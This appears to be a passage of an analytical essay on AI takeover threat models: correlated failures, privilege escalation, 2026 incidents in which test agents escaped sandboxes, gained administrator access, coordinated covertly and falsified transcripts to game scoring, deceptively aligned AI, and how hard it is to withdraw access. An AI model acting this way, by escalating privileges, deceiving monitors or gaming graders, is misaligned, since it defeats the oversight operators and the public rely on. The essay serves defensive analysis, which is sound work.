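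Other assumptions matter too. Each system in the table still has a 30% chance of giving the AI sufficient access.

| Assumption | Chance of having enough systems |
|---|---|
| The AI needs ten particular systems, all independent | 0.0006% |
| A shared cause opens all ten, one time in ten | 10% |
| The shared cause opens nine, and the tenth is independent | 3% |
| The shared cause opens eight, and the other two are independent | 0.9% |
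| The AI needs any ten of twenty independent systems | 5% |

A few systems that the shared cause can't open therefore reduce the risk a lot, even if they are no safer on average than the others. But if the AI can choose among many systems, it may not need a shared cause. Nobody knows how many systems a takeover would need or how easily one could substitute for another, so the calculation can't estimate the actual risk. It also assumes that enough access to each system would give the AI control of society, which is the claim in dispute.

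### What ties systems together

Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures may become correlated if important institutions depend on the same models, infrastructure or decision processes.

When many organisations use the same model, their AIs share the same flaws but not the same access. This makes it more likely that many AIs would attempt a takeover at the same time, but it less directly affects whether they could succeed.

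Shared infrastructure is more likely to affect access. Many organisations rent servers from the same few cloud companies, and many use an outside identity provider, a service that checks who a user is before letting them in. An AI that gained administrator powers at such a provider might be able to enter many customers' systems. The theft of Drift's access tokens in 2025 had a similar effect on a smaller scale.

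Access can also spread from one system to the next without a common provider. The attackers in Ukraine used passwords from the business network to enter the control network. Cortés used each alliance to win the next. In both cases one success made the next more likely, so anyone who treated the systems as independent would have underestimated the overall chance of success.

Using several AI vendors can help if one developer's model has to approve what another's proposes, because both must then fail before harm occurs. If both models have broad access and either can act alone, the second model only adds another potential insider threat.

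Different vendors' systems can also share the same weakness. The three Ukrainian companies used three different systems to manage distribution, but the attackers learned each one and breached all three companies. SANS and E-ISAC report that the attackers used a consistent approach against each company, and that the remote connections into the control networks apparently required only a password. AI models from competing developers might also share flaws if their developers use similar training data and methods.

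Dung and Mai make the same point about AI safety techniques. Several layers of protection help only to the extent that they do not fail under the same conditions. For example, one underlying ability may let an AI persuade the person who approves its actions, deceive an automated monitor and find a flaw in its sandbox, and so get past all three.

Correlation can also help defenders. If one company discovers that a widely used model is misaligned, every other company can learn about it, and the developer may be able to withdraw the model everywhere, whereas ten unrelated intrusions would each have to be discovered separately. The AIs would therefore have to coordinate and act before anyone found their common flaw. Coordination is plausible, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

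### Christiano's correlated automation failure

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described how AIs might act at the same time without a shared plan. The second part of *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a scenario in which training sometimes produces AI systems that try to expand their own influence. They behave well while this serves them, and people give them more and more work. Christiano rejects the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

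People notice small failures and fix them, so there are no medium-sized ones to serve as a stronger warning. Automation keeps spreading until society could not recover from many automated systems failing together. At that point, a system that seeks influence may gain more from a breakdown than from continuing to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then sets off a series of failures. People have to rely on AI systems in conditions very different from those in training, and give these systems influence that people can't take back.

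In Christiano's scenario, the AIs would not need to exchange messages, because the disaster itself could be their signal to act. No single AI would need to control all the important systems beforehand, either. The scenario is therefore a better argument for the control premise than one in which a single AI secretly gains access to everything.

However, it's easier to see how people would lose control in this scenario than how AIs would gain it. A breakdown severe enough to overwhelm human institutions would also interrupt the electricity, repairs and spare parts that AIs depend on. Systems with different goals might obstruct one another, and each would still have to meet the four requirements. If none did, the result would be a terrible collapse with no AI in charge rather than a takeover.

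The scenario also depends on society having passed the point where it could no longer recover, and nobody has established where that point is. The Ukrainian companies had not reached it in 2015, because their crews could still restore power without the control software. A country could test how far it is from that point by having its utilities, banks and telephone companies practise working without their AI systems, ideally all at once, because an exercise at a single company would not show whether the others could still help it.

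## Whether privilege escalation is a new approach phase

An AI installed in a company does not have to break in, but it may still lack the access it needs. The invoice agent at the electricity company can pay suppliers but has no permissions in the substations. If it were misaligned and aimed to control the electricity supply, it would first have to gain an administrator's account, then access to the control network, and then some way to stop the engineers from taking both back. Someone might notice any of these steps before the agent could do much.

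Privilege escalation might therefore be an approach phase that happens inside the systems where an AI is already deployed. If so, the premise that a takeover would come without warning is false for every AI that would need more permissions than it has. But a warning helps only if it comes early enough and people understand it. An escalation that takes one afternoon, or that looks like routine maintenance, might leave defenders no better off than if there had been no approach phase.

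### Escalation compared with a military approach

| | Military approach | Privilege escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About seven months for Cortés, from his landing to his entry into Tenochtitlan | Hours to weeks in the best-documented case of 2026 |
| Visibility | Anyone along the route can see the army, though not always its purpose | Mostly entries in computer logs, which someone has to read and interpret |
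| Reversibility | Defenders have to defeat the army or drive it out | People can cancel credentials and rebuild servers, but they can't recall copied data |
| What the defender can do meanwhile | Gather troops, find allies, withhold food | Disconnect systems, change passwords, stop the AI |

Defenders have less time to respond to an AI that is escalating its privileges than to an army, but they also need less. Raising troops takes weeks, while cancelling an agent's credentials takes minutes. That is easy enough to do on suspicion alone, but disconnecting a system also stops the legitimate work on it, so staff have a reason to wait until they are sure.

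Unlike sightings of an army, logs let people go back months later and work out what happened. This helps only if the logs are complete and the AI has not altered them. Defenders also have to find every place where the AI has gained access, because an AI that loses one stolen password may have another.

### How long human intruders take

Human intruders have sometimes had a long approach phase without anyone stopping them. The attackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 appear to have had access for more than six months, during which they moved from the business network to the control network. Terry Childs kept the passwords to San Francisco's network to himself for more than a year before the city demanded them.

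The Trellix survey gives a rough idea of how long an insider has at a typical company, which two famous cases can't show. Its respondents' estimates put the time to detect an insider incident and respond at about 15 hours. The real time may be longer, because the respondents were judging their own work.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged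 16.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower imitates a network with operational technology, and no model had completed it before.

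Both simulations begin after the attacker has gained a first foothold in the network, which is roughly where an AI that people had installed would start. This makes them a reasonable test of whether a model can escalate on its own, but a poor test of whether anyone would notice. The networks have no staff or software defending them, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI still described its simulations this way in July. The published results also measure the models' effort in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes, so we can't tell from them how many hours a defender would have had.

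Models are quickly getting better at such work. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, though AISI's tests include only six tasks of eight hours or more, too few to measure the newest models well. The trend suggests that more AIs will be able to complete a long escalation without human help, but not necessarily that they will do it faster.

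### Starting with an ordinary researcher's access

AISI also tested escalation on a copy of its own research platform, which is closer to the situation in the thesis. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but contained no real data. In one part of the exercise, described in AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, an agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read.

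One model succeeded in finding a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data, for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers have since fixed the flaw. They could follow the path once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use credentials and unexpected traffic. AISI had instructed the models to look for a way through, so the exercise measures their ability to escalate privileges rather than their inclination to do so.

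### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents repeatedly reached systems nobody meant them to reach. The fullest accounts come from the organisations that ran the agents: a technical report by OpenAI, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) covers what an agent opened in Australia. The timing of a September incident comes from a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November, summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

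| Date and operator | What the agents reached | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April, Anthropic | Systems of three organisations, including a database | Anthropic, on 24 July | At least 12 weeks for the earliest case |
| 18 June, OpenAI | Non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Not the Australian government, which learned of it from outside | 12 weeks until the government knew, on 10 September |
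| 26 June, OpenAI | Administrator access to a service inside OpenAI | OpenAI's monitoring, on 27 June | One day to the first alert, nine to a response |
| 11–13 July, OpenAI | Administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's servers, and private code | Hugging Face, without knowing whose agents they were | Nine days until OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, on 20 July |
| 25–28 July, AISI | A public software platform, where an agent tried to plant malicious code | AISI's general security monitoring, on 28 July | Up to three days to the alert, then about an hour to contain |
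| 20 September, OpenAI | An outside chatbot | OpenAI | Minutes to detect and two hours to stop, according to California |

The victims often did not notice. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the two organisations it managed to contact had not detected anything. The most serious case exposed several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package in a public library. The library's own security systems removed the package after about an hour, which would be a very good detection time for most companies, but by then it had run on 15 real computers.

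OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that some of the activity involved data on US government websites. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of these incidents public. The courts have not tested these allegations, and losing control of an agent doesn't mean it successfully attacked anyone.

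Manifold Security, which sells AI security, keeps a list of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the list had 59 entries by the end of October, with a median of 70 days from the first action to public disclosure. A company may know about an incident long before disclosing it, so the time to detection is probably shorter. But the list omits incidents that nobody noticed, so it understates the problem by an unknown amount.

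Later in the year, several attacks involved agents whose operators are unknown. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a report that AI agents had reached Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. In December, *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the AI search company Perplexity had blocked an agent looking for its cloud credentials, and that related attacks had obtained such credentials at two other companies.

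The shortest claimed time is 14 minutes. David Kennedy, a former NSA hacker, said on CNN that AI agents had stolen data from one of his customers and encrypted all its files in that time. The company noticed about four and a half hours later, when its systems started to fail. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* notes that nobody has independently verified his account, so it deserves much less weight than the published reports.

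### The weeks before the attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident had something close to an approach phase, and OpenAI saw parts of it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during tests of how well they could break into software. The tests ran in a sandbox intended to keep the agents off the internet.

The first signs came weeks earlier. By 26 May, agents in a training run had found a way onto the internet, and around that time one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent with internet access it should not have had. On 26 June, agents in a hacking test gained administrator access to an internal service that supplied them with software. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that nobody needed to stop it.

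On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service, and it failed. This time, OpenAI's responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

The attack on Hugging Face's own systems began on 11 July. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI did not realize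 until 20 July, while investigating an alert about agents that had attacked its own systems, that they were connected to the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's staff had two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the attack, far more than the 15 hours in the Trellix survey. That was enough time to respond, but they misunderstood what they saw, much as the Inca emperor misjudged Pizarro. A test of hacking skills is full of activity that looks like hacking, so an alert about it seemed normal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that California's complaint makes the same point about the June alert.

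People can undo much of an escalation, but stopping one agent doesn't always end it, because another can continue from anything they miss. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages, and then started to rebuild the affected servers. The day before, agents running a different model had regained administrator access by using material that earlier agents had left behind. In AISI's incident, later agents also found and reused accounts from an earlier run.

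### Whether defenders can trust the traces

After an intrusion, defenders depend on records of what the agents did. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scoring them.

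Many of the agents had an impossible task and looked for a way to pass anyway. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two may have counted different things, but the disagreement matters because a defender who can't rely on the logs loses the main advantage they have against escalation compared with a military approach.

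OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers as well as the automated scorer. An AI attempting a takeover would have a much stronger reason to do so. The volume of records is also a problem. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### How far these incidents resemble a takeover attempt

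None of these incidents was an attempted takeover, because the agents had other aims. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI concluded that its agents acted as they did to complete their task.

The conditions were unusual too. OpenAI ran its tests with reduced safeguards, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them, so they mostly mistook real companies for part of the exercise. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but an older one continued.

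OpenAI reports that the review system it uses in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product cut the agents' tendency to compromise other systems by more than 99%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but agents in ordinary use plausibly escalate privileges far less often than agents in hacking tests.

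These differences make escalation look more common than it probably is, and may also make it look easier to notice. Agents that overload a service until it fails are not trying to stay hidden. An AI with a long-term plan could gain one small permission a month and avoid anything that might set off an alert. Its approach phase would be much longer, but each step would be harder to see. Nobody has documented such a case, so it is unknown whether the extra time would help defenders more than the extra caution would help the AI.

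### Does the phase give enough warning?

There is a good case that it does. Agents left records in every incident above, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert one day after they took over the internal service. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the alert. Warnings can also spread between organisations. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic began its review on 23 July because of that disclosure, and by 24 July it had found all three of its own incidents.

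A takeover would also take many more steps than any of these attacks, so defenders who are unlikely to stop the AI at any one step could still be likely to stop it overall. Suppose an AI needs to take over ten networks, each network takes 32 steps, as in AISI's simulation, and defenders have a 1% chance of noticing and stopping the AI at each step. If the steps are independent, the AI has a 72% chance of taking one network (0.99^32) but only a 4% chance of taking all ten (0.99^320).

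But the steps are unlikely to be independent. The basic alerting system in AISI's exercise missed all of the agent's activity, so a longer attack would not have given defenders using that system more chances to detect it. Ten companies with the same system would share the same blind spot. Copies of an AI could also attack all ten networks at once. A warning from one company would then have to reach the others within hours, but the median time to public disclosure is 70 days.

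Speed is another reason for doubt. The agents at Hugging Face gained administrator-level access in less than 13 hours, sooner than a typical company in the Trellix survey would have responded. Some other victims noticed nothing for weeks. Even a prompt alert helps little if the person who reads it thinks the activity is normal, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June.

The evidence that an approach phase exists is stronger than the evidence that people can make use of it. In 2026, investigators could usually work out from the traces what had happened, but nobody could reliably use them to prevent it. This is close to what Karnofsky expects of a takeover. It doesn't show that a takeover would succeed, because two days of administrator access to one company's servers is far less than control of a society. If an AI had to spend months extending and defending its access after the first break-in, people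 could still respond in time.

### When the AI needs no further permissions

An AI needs no approach phase if people have already granted it all the access it needs. AISI's incident in July illustrates this on a small scale. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. No agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems, but in 10 of 122 runs, agents used the access they had to take a total of 19 unauthorized actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

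In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The agent did not need to escape to do this, so there was no escape for AISI to detect. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and noticed the misuse only because its general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving its systems.

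The same could happen with an agent whose authority is much wider than its permissions. The water utility's maintenance agent can take pumps offline through the schedule without gaining any new permissions, so software that looks for privilege escalation would find nothing. An AI that inherits an older model's credentials in an update would not need to escalate either, if those credentials were broad enough.

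No known deployment gives an AI enough access to take over a society in this way. But the more access people grant, the less an AI has to acquire on its own, and the shorter the approach phase becomes. Least privilege is therefore useful even where a capable AI could eventually get past it, because the AI would have to do things that an ordinary agent has no reason to do, such as trying credentials it was never given. AISI's more advanced monitoring was able to flag these actions.

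## Access that people grant, and whether they can take it back

An AI that waits for people to give it more access does not need to escalate its privileges. Whether a takeover by such an AI would come without warning depends on how much access people would grant and whether they could take it back once they became worried.

### Why people might keep granting access

Sabien's essay for MIRI makes the fullest case that people would grant AI a great deal of access, starting with ordinary business decisions. Companies adopt AI because it saves money, and they generally want the best system they can afford. In 2016 Google used AI from DeepMind to cut its server-cooling energy by 40%. Companies soon come to treat savings like that as normal, and nobody wants to give them up. AI also makes it cheaper to switch to a better system, because it can convert a company's old data and software.

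Sabien concludes that the most capable system at any time will tend to have the most uses. An AI that could threaten all of humanity would almost by definition be the most capable one, so it would probably already be running many important things.

Spending in 2026 did not quite follow this pattern. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, its most powerful model for general use. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that companies now use a variety of models and have realised that most tasks don't need the most advanced ones. The payments company Ramp tracks spending by 70,000 American companies. According to 24tv.ua's *Пользователи массово отказываются от лучших продуктов Anthropic в пользу дешевых аналогов*, Ramp found that Fable 5's share of spending on Anthropic's tools levelled off at 11%. Customers kept it for the hardest tasks and used cheaper models for routine work.

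These figures count against the claim that the best system is used the most, but they show little about access. A company's hardest tasks may also need the widest permissions, and a later model cheap enough for routine work may be as capable as Fable 5.

Sabien next argues that supervising AIs can put firms at a disadvantage. He imagines two investment firms with equally powerful trading AIs. One has a team that works out why the AI recommends each trade before the firm acts on it, while the other follows every recommendation without checking. Once such AIs reliably outperform human traders, the firm that doesn't check makes much more money, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Sabien expects the same in other fields, and he thinks people will be unable to understand some of the best plans at all, much as a dog can benefit from veterinary medicine but could never have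 planned the supply chain behind the drugs.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each trade earns $100 on average, the careful firm makes 50 trades a day, and the careless firm makes 1,000. The careless firm earns $95,000 more each day, or about $119 million over five years with 250 trading days each. Checking is financially worth it for the careful firm only if it prevents a loss larger than that, and only if the loss would fall on the firm rather than on other people.

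The example also leaves out cheaper safeguards, such as a circuit breaker for large losses. A firm could follow every recommendation and still have one, and it would cost almost nothing on a normal day.

### Why withdrawal might be hard

Sabien expects people to lose more by removing AI with each generation of systems. Suppose a hospital saves 100 lives a week, adopts AI, and then saves 200. A proposal to remove the AI would then sound like a decision to let 100 people die every week, even though it would return the hospital to what everyone accepted a year earlier.

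Shutting down AI across a whole economy would also need agreement among people who don't trust one another. Sabien cites an example from 1931, when the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes to honour Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics said it would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Sabien admits that a tribute is a weak reason for a blackout. But an AI shutdown would last longer, many people would deny that the threat was real, and some reasonable-sounding expert would always argue that one more step was safe.

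Sabien calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option, meaning that a shutdown is physically possible but shouldn't be expected. This may be too pessimistic, since many governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks in early 2020, without full agreement at home or abroad. However, people were already dying of Covid-19 when those governments acted, and an AI that behaved well until it was ready to take over would give them no such warning.

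### A state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues also expect economic and strategic pressure to widen AI's access, leading to what they call a "state of vulnerability". Society is in this state when a sufficiently capable AI has enough resources, affordances, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control, or could get them by itself. People can create this state by granting access, or an AI can by getting around its limits.

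Nothing harmful has to happen at that point. Stix and colleagues compare the situation to sitting on a powder keg, which explodes only if something ignites it. They call whatever triggers the harm a catalyst, and it can be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", in which an AI fails for some other reason. Until then, a loss of control may be "suspended", perhaps because safeguards are restraining the AI or because it is still accumulating resources. People may not know whether they are in this situation, or what is keeping them safe.

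Only misalignment could lead to a takeover, and a misaligned AI is dangerous partly because it can choose when to act.

Stix and colleagues think that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually end in a loss of control. Each change in an AI's abilities, permissions or surroundings is a new chance for something to go wrong, and nobody can prove in advance that it won't. They give no probabilities, so "eventually" could mean very different things. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 40% over 50 years. If the risk started at 1% but people learned enough to halve it every year, the total would stay below 2%. The argument therefore holds only if the risk doesn't fall quickly. Stix and colleagues give reasons to think it won't, such as growing capabilities, but they don't establish it.

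They would prefer that society avoid the state altogether but consider this implausible. Otherwise, they recommend holding off any loss of control indefinitely through monitoring, technical limits on what AI can do, and emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

People might also lose control of society without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot work without people. Citizens influence them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but also simply because companies need workers and customers and governments need taxpayers.

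In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did most of the work, income would no longer go mainly to workers. They would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens.

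Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence in one area, they become weaker in the others, which makes it harder for citizens to protect themselves by voting for protective laws. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can spend some of the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. Anyone who refuses loses to competitors who take part.

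The result might be comfortable at first. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay rich but have a shrinking say in what the economy produces, and absolute disempowerment when people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

The obvious objection is that labour's share of income has stayed stable through a century of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, whereas AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work. Their argument is reasonable, but it is a prediction about AI that does not exist yet. If most people did lose power, a small group of humans who owned the AIs might keep it for themselves, although Kulveit and colleagues think much of it could pass to the AI systems.

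Most of this process would not be a takeover in the sense used here, because people give up each piece of influence without anyone overcoming their resistance. But it would make it harder for them to take back the access they granted. Workers whose labor nobody needs can't force their employer to switch off its AI by threatening to strike. A misaligned AI could then face people who are much less able to resist it, without having done anything to weaken them.

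### The case that people will limit AI's power

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with most of these predictions. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change its environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but argue that an AI's power also depends on what people connect it to and what they allow it to do.

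People could therefore prevent a loss of control by keeping capable AIs from becoming powerful, or by trying to ensure that powerful AIs have good goals. Writers who fear superintelligence tend to think that only good goals would help. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to limit AIs' power, and they give several reasons to think that organisations will do so.

Organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that tests miss. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly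 from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which happens only after somebody suspects an infection.

A second reason, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, is that an AI would have to prove itself reliable in less critical work long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it, and nobody would put it in charge of a factory.

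Finally, regulation and liability can punish companies that move too fast. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore most of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such races end when rules make companies pay for the damage they cause. They see the same effect among self-driving car developers. Waymo, which was cautious, became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

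This is a good answer to the example of the two trading firms. A firm that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to check its AI, and a rule that binds both firms removes much of the advantage of being careless. The answer is weaker when nobody can see the harm or trace it to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is why regulators have been slow to deal with social media. A misaligned AI waiting for more access would cause no visible harm, so nobody would have grounds to sue.

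The paper excludes military AI, citing its classified capabilities and distinctive dynamics. This leaves a large gap here, because the pressures that restrain companies barely apply to armies. An army has no customers who can leave for a safer competitor, and generals may worry more about a rival's AI than about faults in their own.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, points out that people have already given AI access to consequential decisions. It cites the US armed forces' wide use of AI and the Pentagon's request to use Anthropic's most advanced model for "all lawful purposes", which could include autonomous weapons and surveillance using bulk data. The request doesn't establish that the model was deployed for these purposes, but it shows that a powerful customer sought wide permissions before there could be a long record of reliability in those roles.

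### An AI that behaves well until it has enough access

The claim that AIs must earn important roles is much more reassuring about systems that fail openly than about deceptively aligned ones, which appear to share people's goals during tests and early use but act differently once they have enough power.

Suppose a company tries out 100 AI systems in unimportant roles. Eighty are safe, 15 are openly faulty, and five are misaligned but behave well until they have more access. If the trial works perfectly, the company rejects the 15 faulty systems and promotes the other 85, so the share of deceptive systems rises from 5% to almost 6%. The trial was worth doing because it removed most of the dangerous systems, but it removed none of the deceptive ones, which are the kind that matters for a takeover.

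Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, but they consider it an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internal workings, which an AI can't easily disguise if researchers know what to look for, and can use other AIs to detect deception. Even if an AI deceives everyone, it still faces financial controls, safety rules and other defences outside the model. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the problem of deception may not be solvable and that models tend to become harder to interpret as they become more capable.

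Neither side can settle this with the evidence so far. The company in the example would need a test that deceptive systems fail more often than safe ones, so a longer trial of the same kind would not help. The test could examine a system's internal reasoning, or present a fake opportunity to seize power that the system cannot tell from a real one.

Granting access slowly still helps somewhat against a deceptive AI. The AI has to judge when it has enough access to take over, and if it acts too early, it reveals itself while people can still stop it. A company that widens access in small steps gives the AI more chances to make that mistake. If there are many copies of the AI or several misaligned models, one of them may act too early and alert people to the others.

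Organisations also undermine the trial when they give a new model the credentials its predecessor earned. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how a careful organisation would adopt a new system, but many organisations may treat a new model as just an upgrade to a system they already trust.

### Access that outlasts its purpose

A single agent's access should be the easiest kind of access to withdraw, since a company needs nobody else's permission to remove it. But a 2026 Delinea survey found that 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI's access when a session ended, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*.

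Some companies in the survey remove permissions on a fixed schedule, while others leave them active until an audit or rely on employees to disconnect the tools. Cancelling an agent's credential may not end its access, because a session it started with that credential can continue. Only 36% of IT respondents could always trace an AI's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. If the others had to withdraw access quickly, they might not know whom to ask whether a permission was safe to remove.

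Delinea sells identity security, so these results suit its business. The 42% figure means that access lasts by default in many companies, though an administrator could still remove it by hand. An AI's access can therefore grow without anyone deciding to expand it, because people add permissions for each new task and forget the old ones. People also grant some of this access outside the official process. In the survey, 76% of employees said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems.

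### When the US government had Fable 5 switched off

A much larger withdrawal took place in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

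The government's reason for the controls was unrelated to takeover. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their technique led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic objected that weaker models could do the same, but it trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that global access to Fable 5 returned the next day. The model had been unavailable for more than 18 days.

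Most users could continue with a different model. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reports that new sessions ran on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not cover. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, and software that requested Fable 5 by name stopped working until someone changed it. The advisory firm Twimbit judged that the immediate damage was limited because most companies had not built anything serious on a three-day-old model.

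The suspension weakens Sabien's claim that a large shutdown needs broad agreement. After one letter from one government, Anthropic switched off Fable 5, a model it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It could do this without anyone persuading the users because the model ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled.

But switching off one model is very different from withdrawing AI from an economy. Users lost a new product and kept all the older ones, so the suspension did not test what happens when they have no fallback. If the concern had been misalignment, the automatic move to Opus 4.8 might not have helped much, because two models from the same developer could share the same flaw. The analyst firm Gartner advised companies not to rely on the automatic replacement and to pause work that could not tolerate changes in quality or safety behaviour, which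 implies that at least some work could stop for a while.

The lessons people drew from the suspension could make the next one harder. Forrester's *Total Recall* advised companies to make it easy to move their work between AI providers, consider providers outside the United States as backups, and explore running models on their own hardware. In Britain, AM.ee reports, the minister for AI raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. These are sensible precautions against losing a supplier, but they also mean more AI would keep running after an order from Washington. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall a copy that a customer has downloaded.

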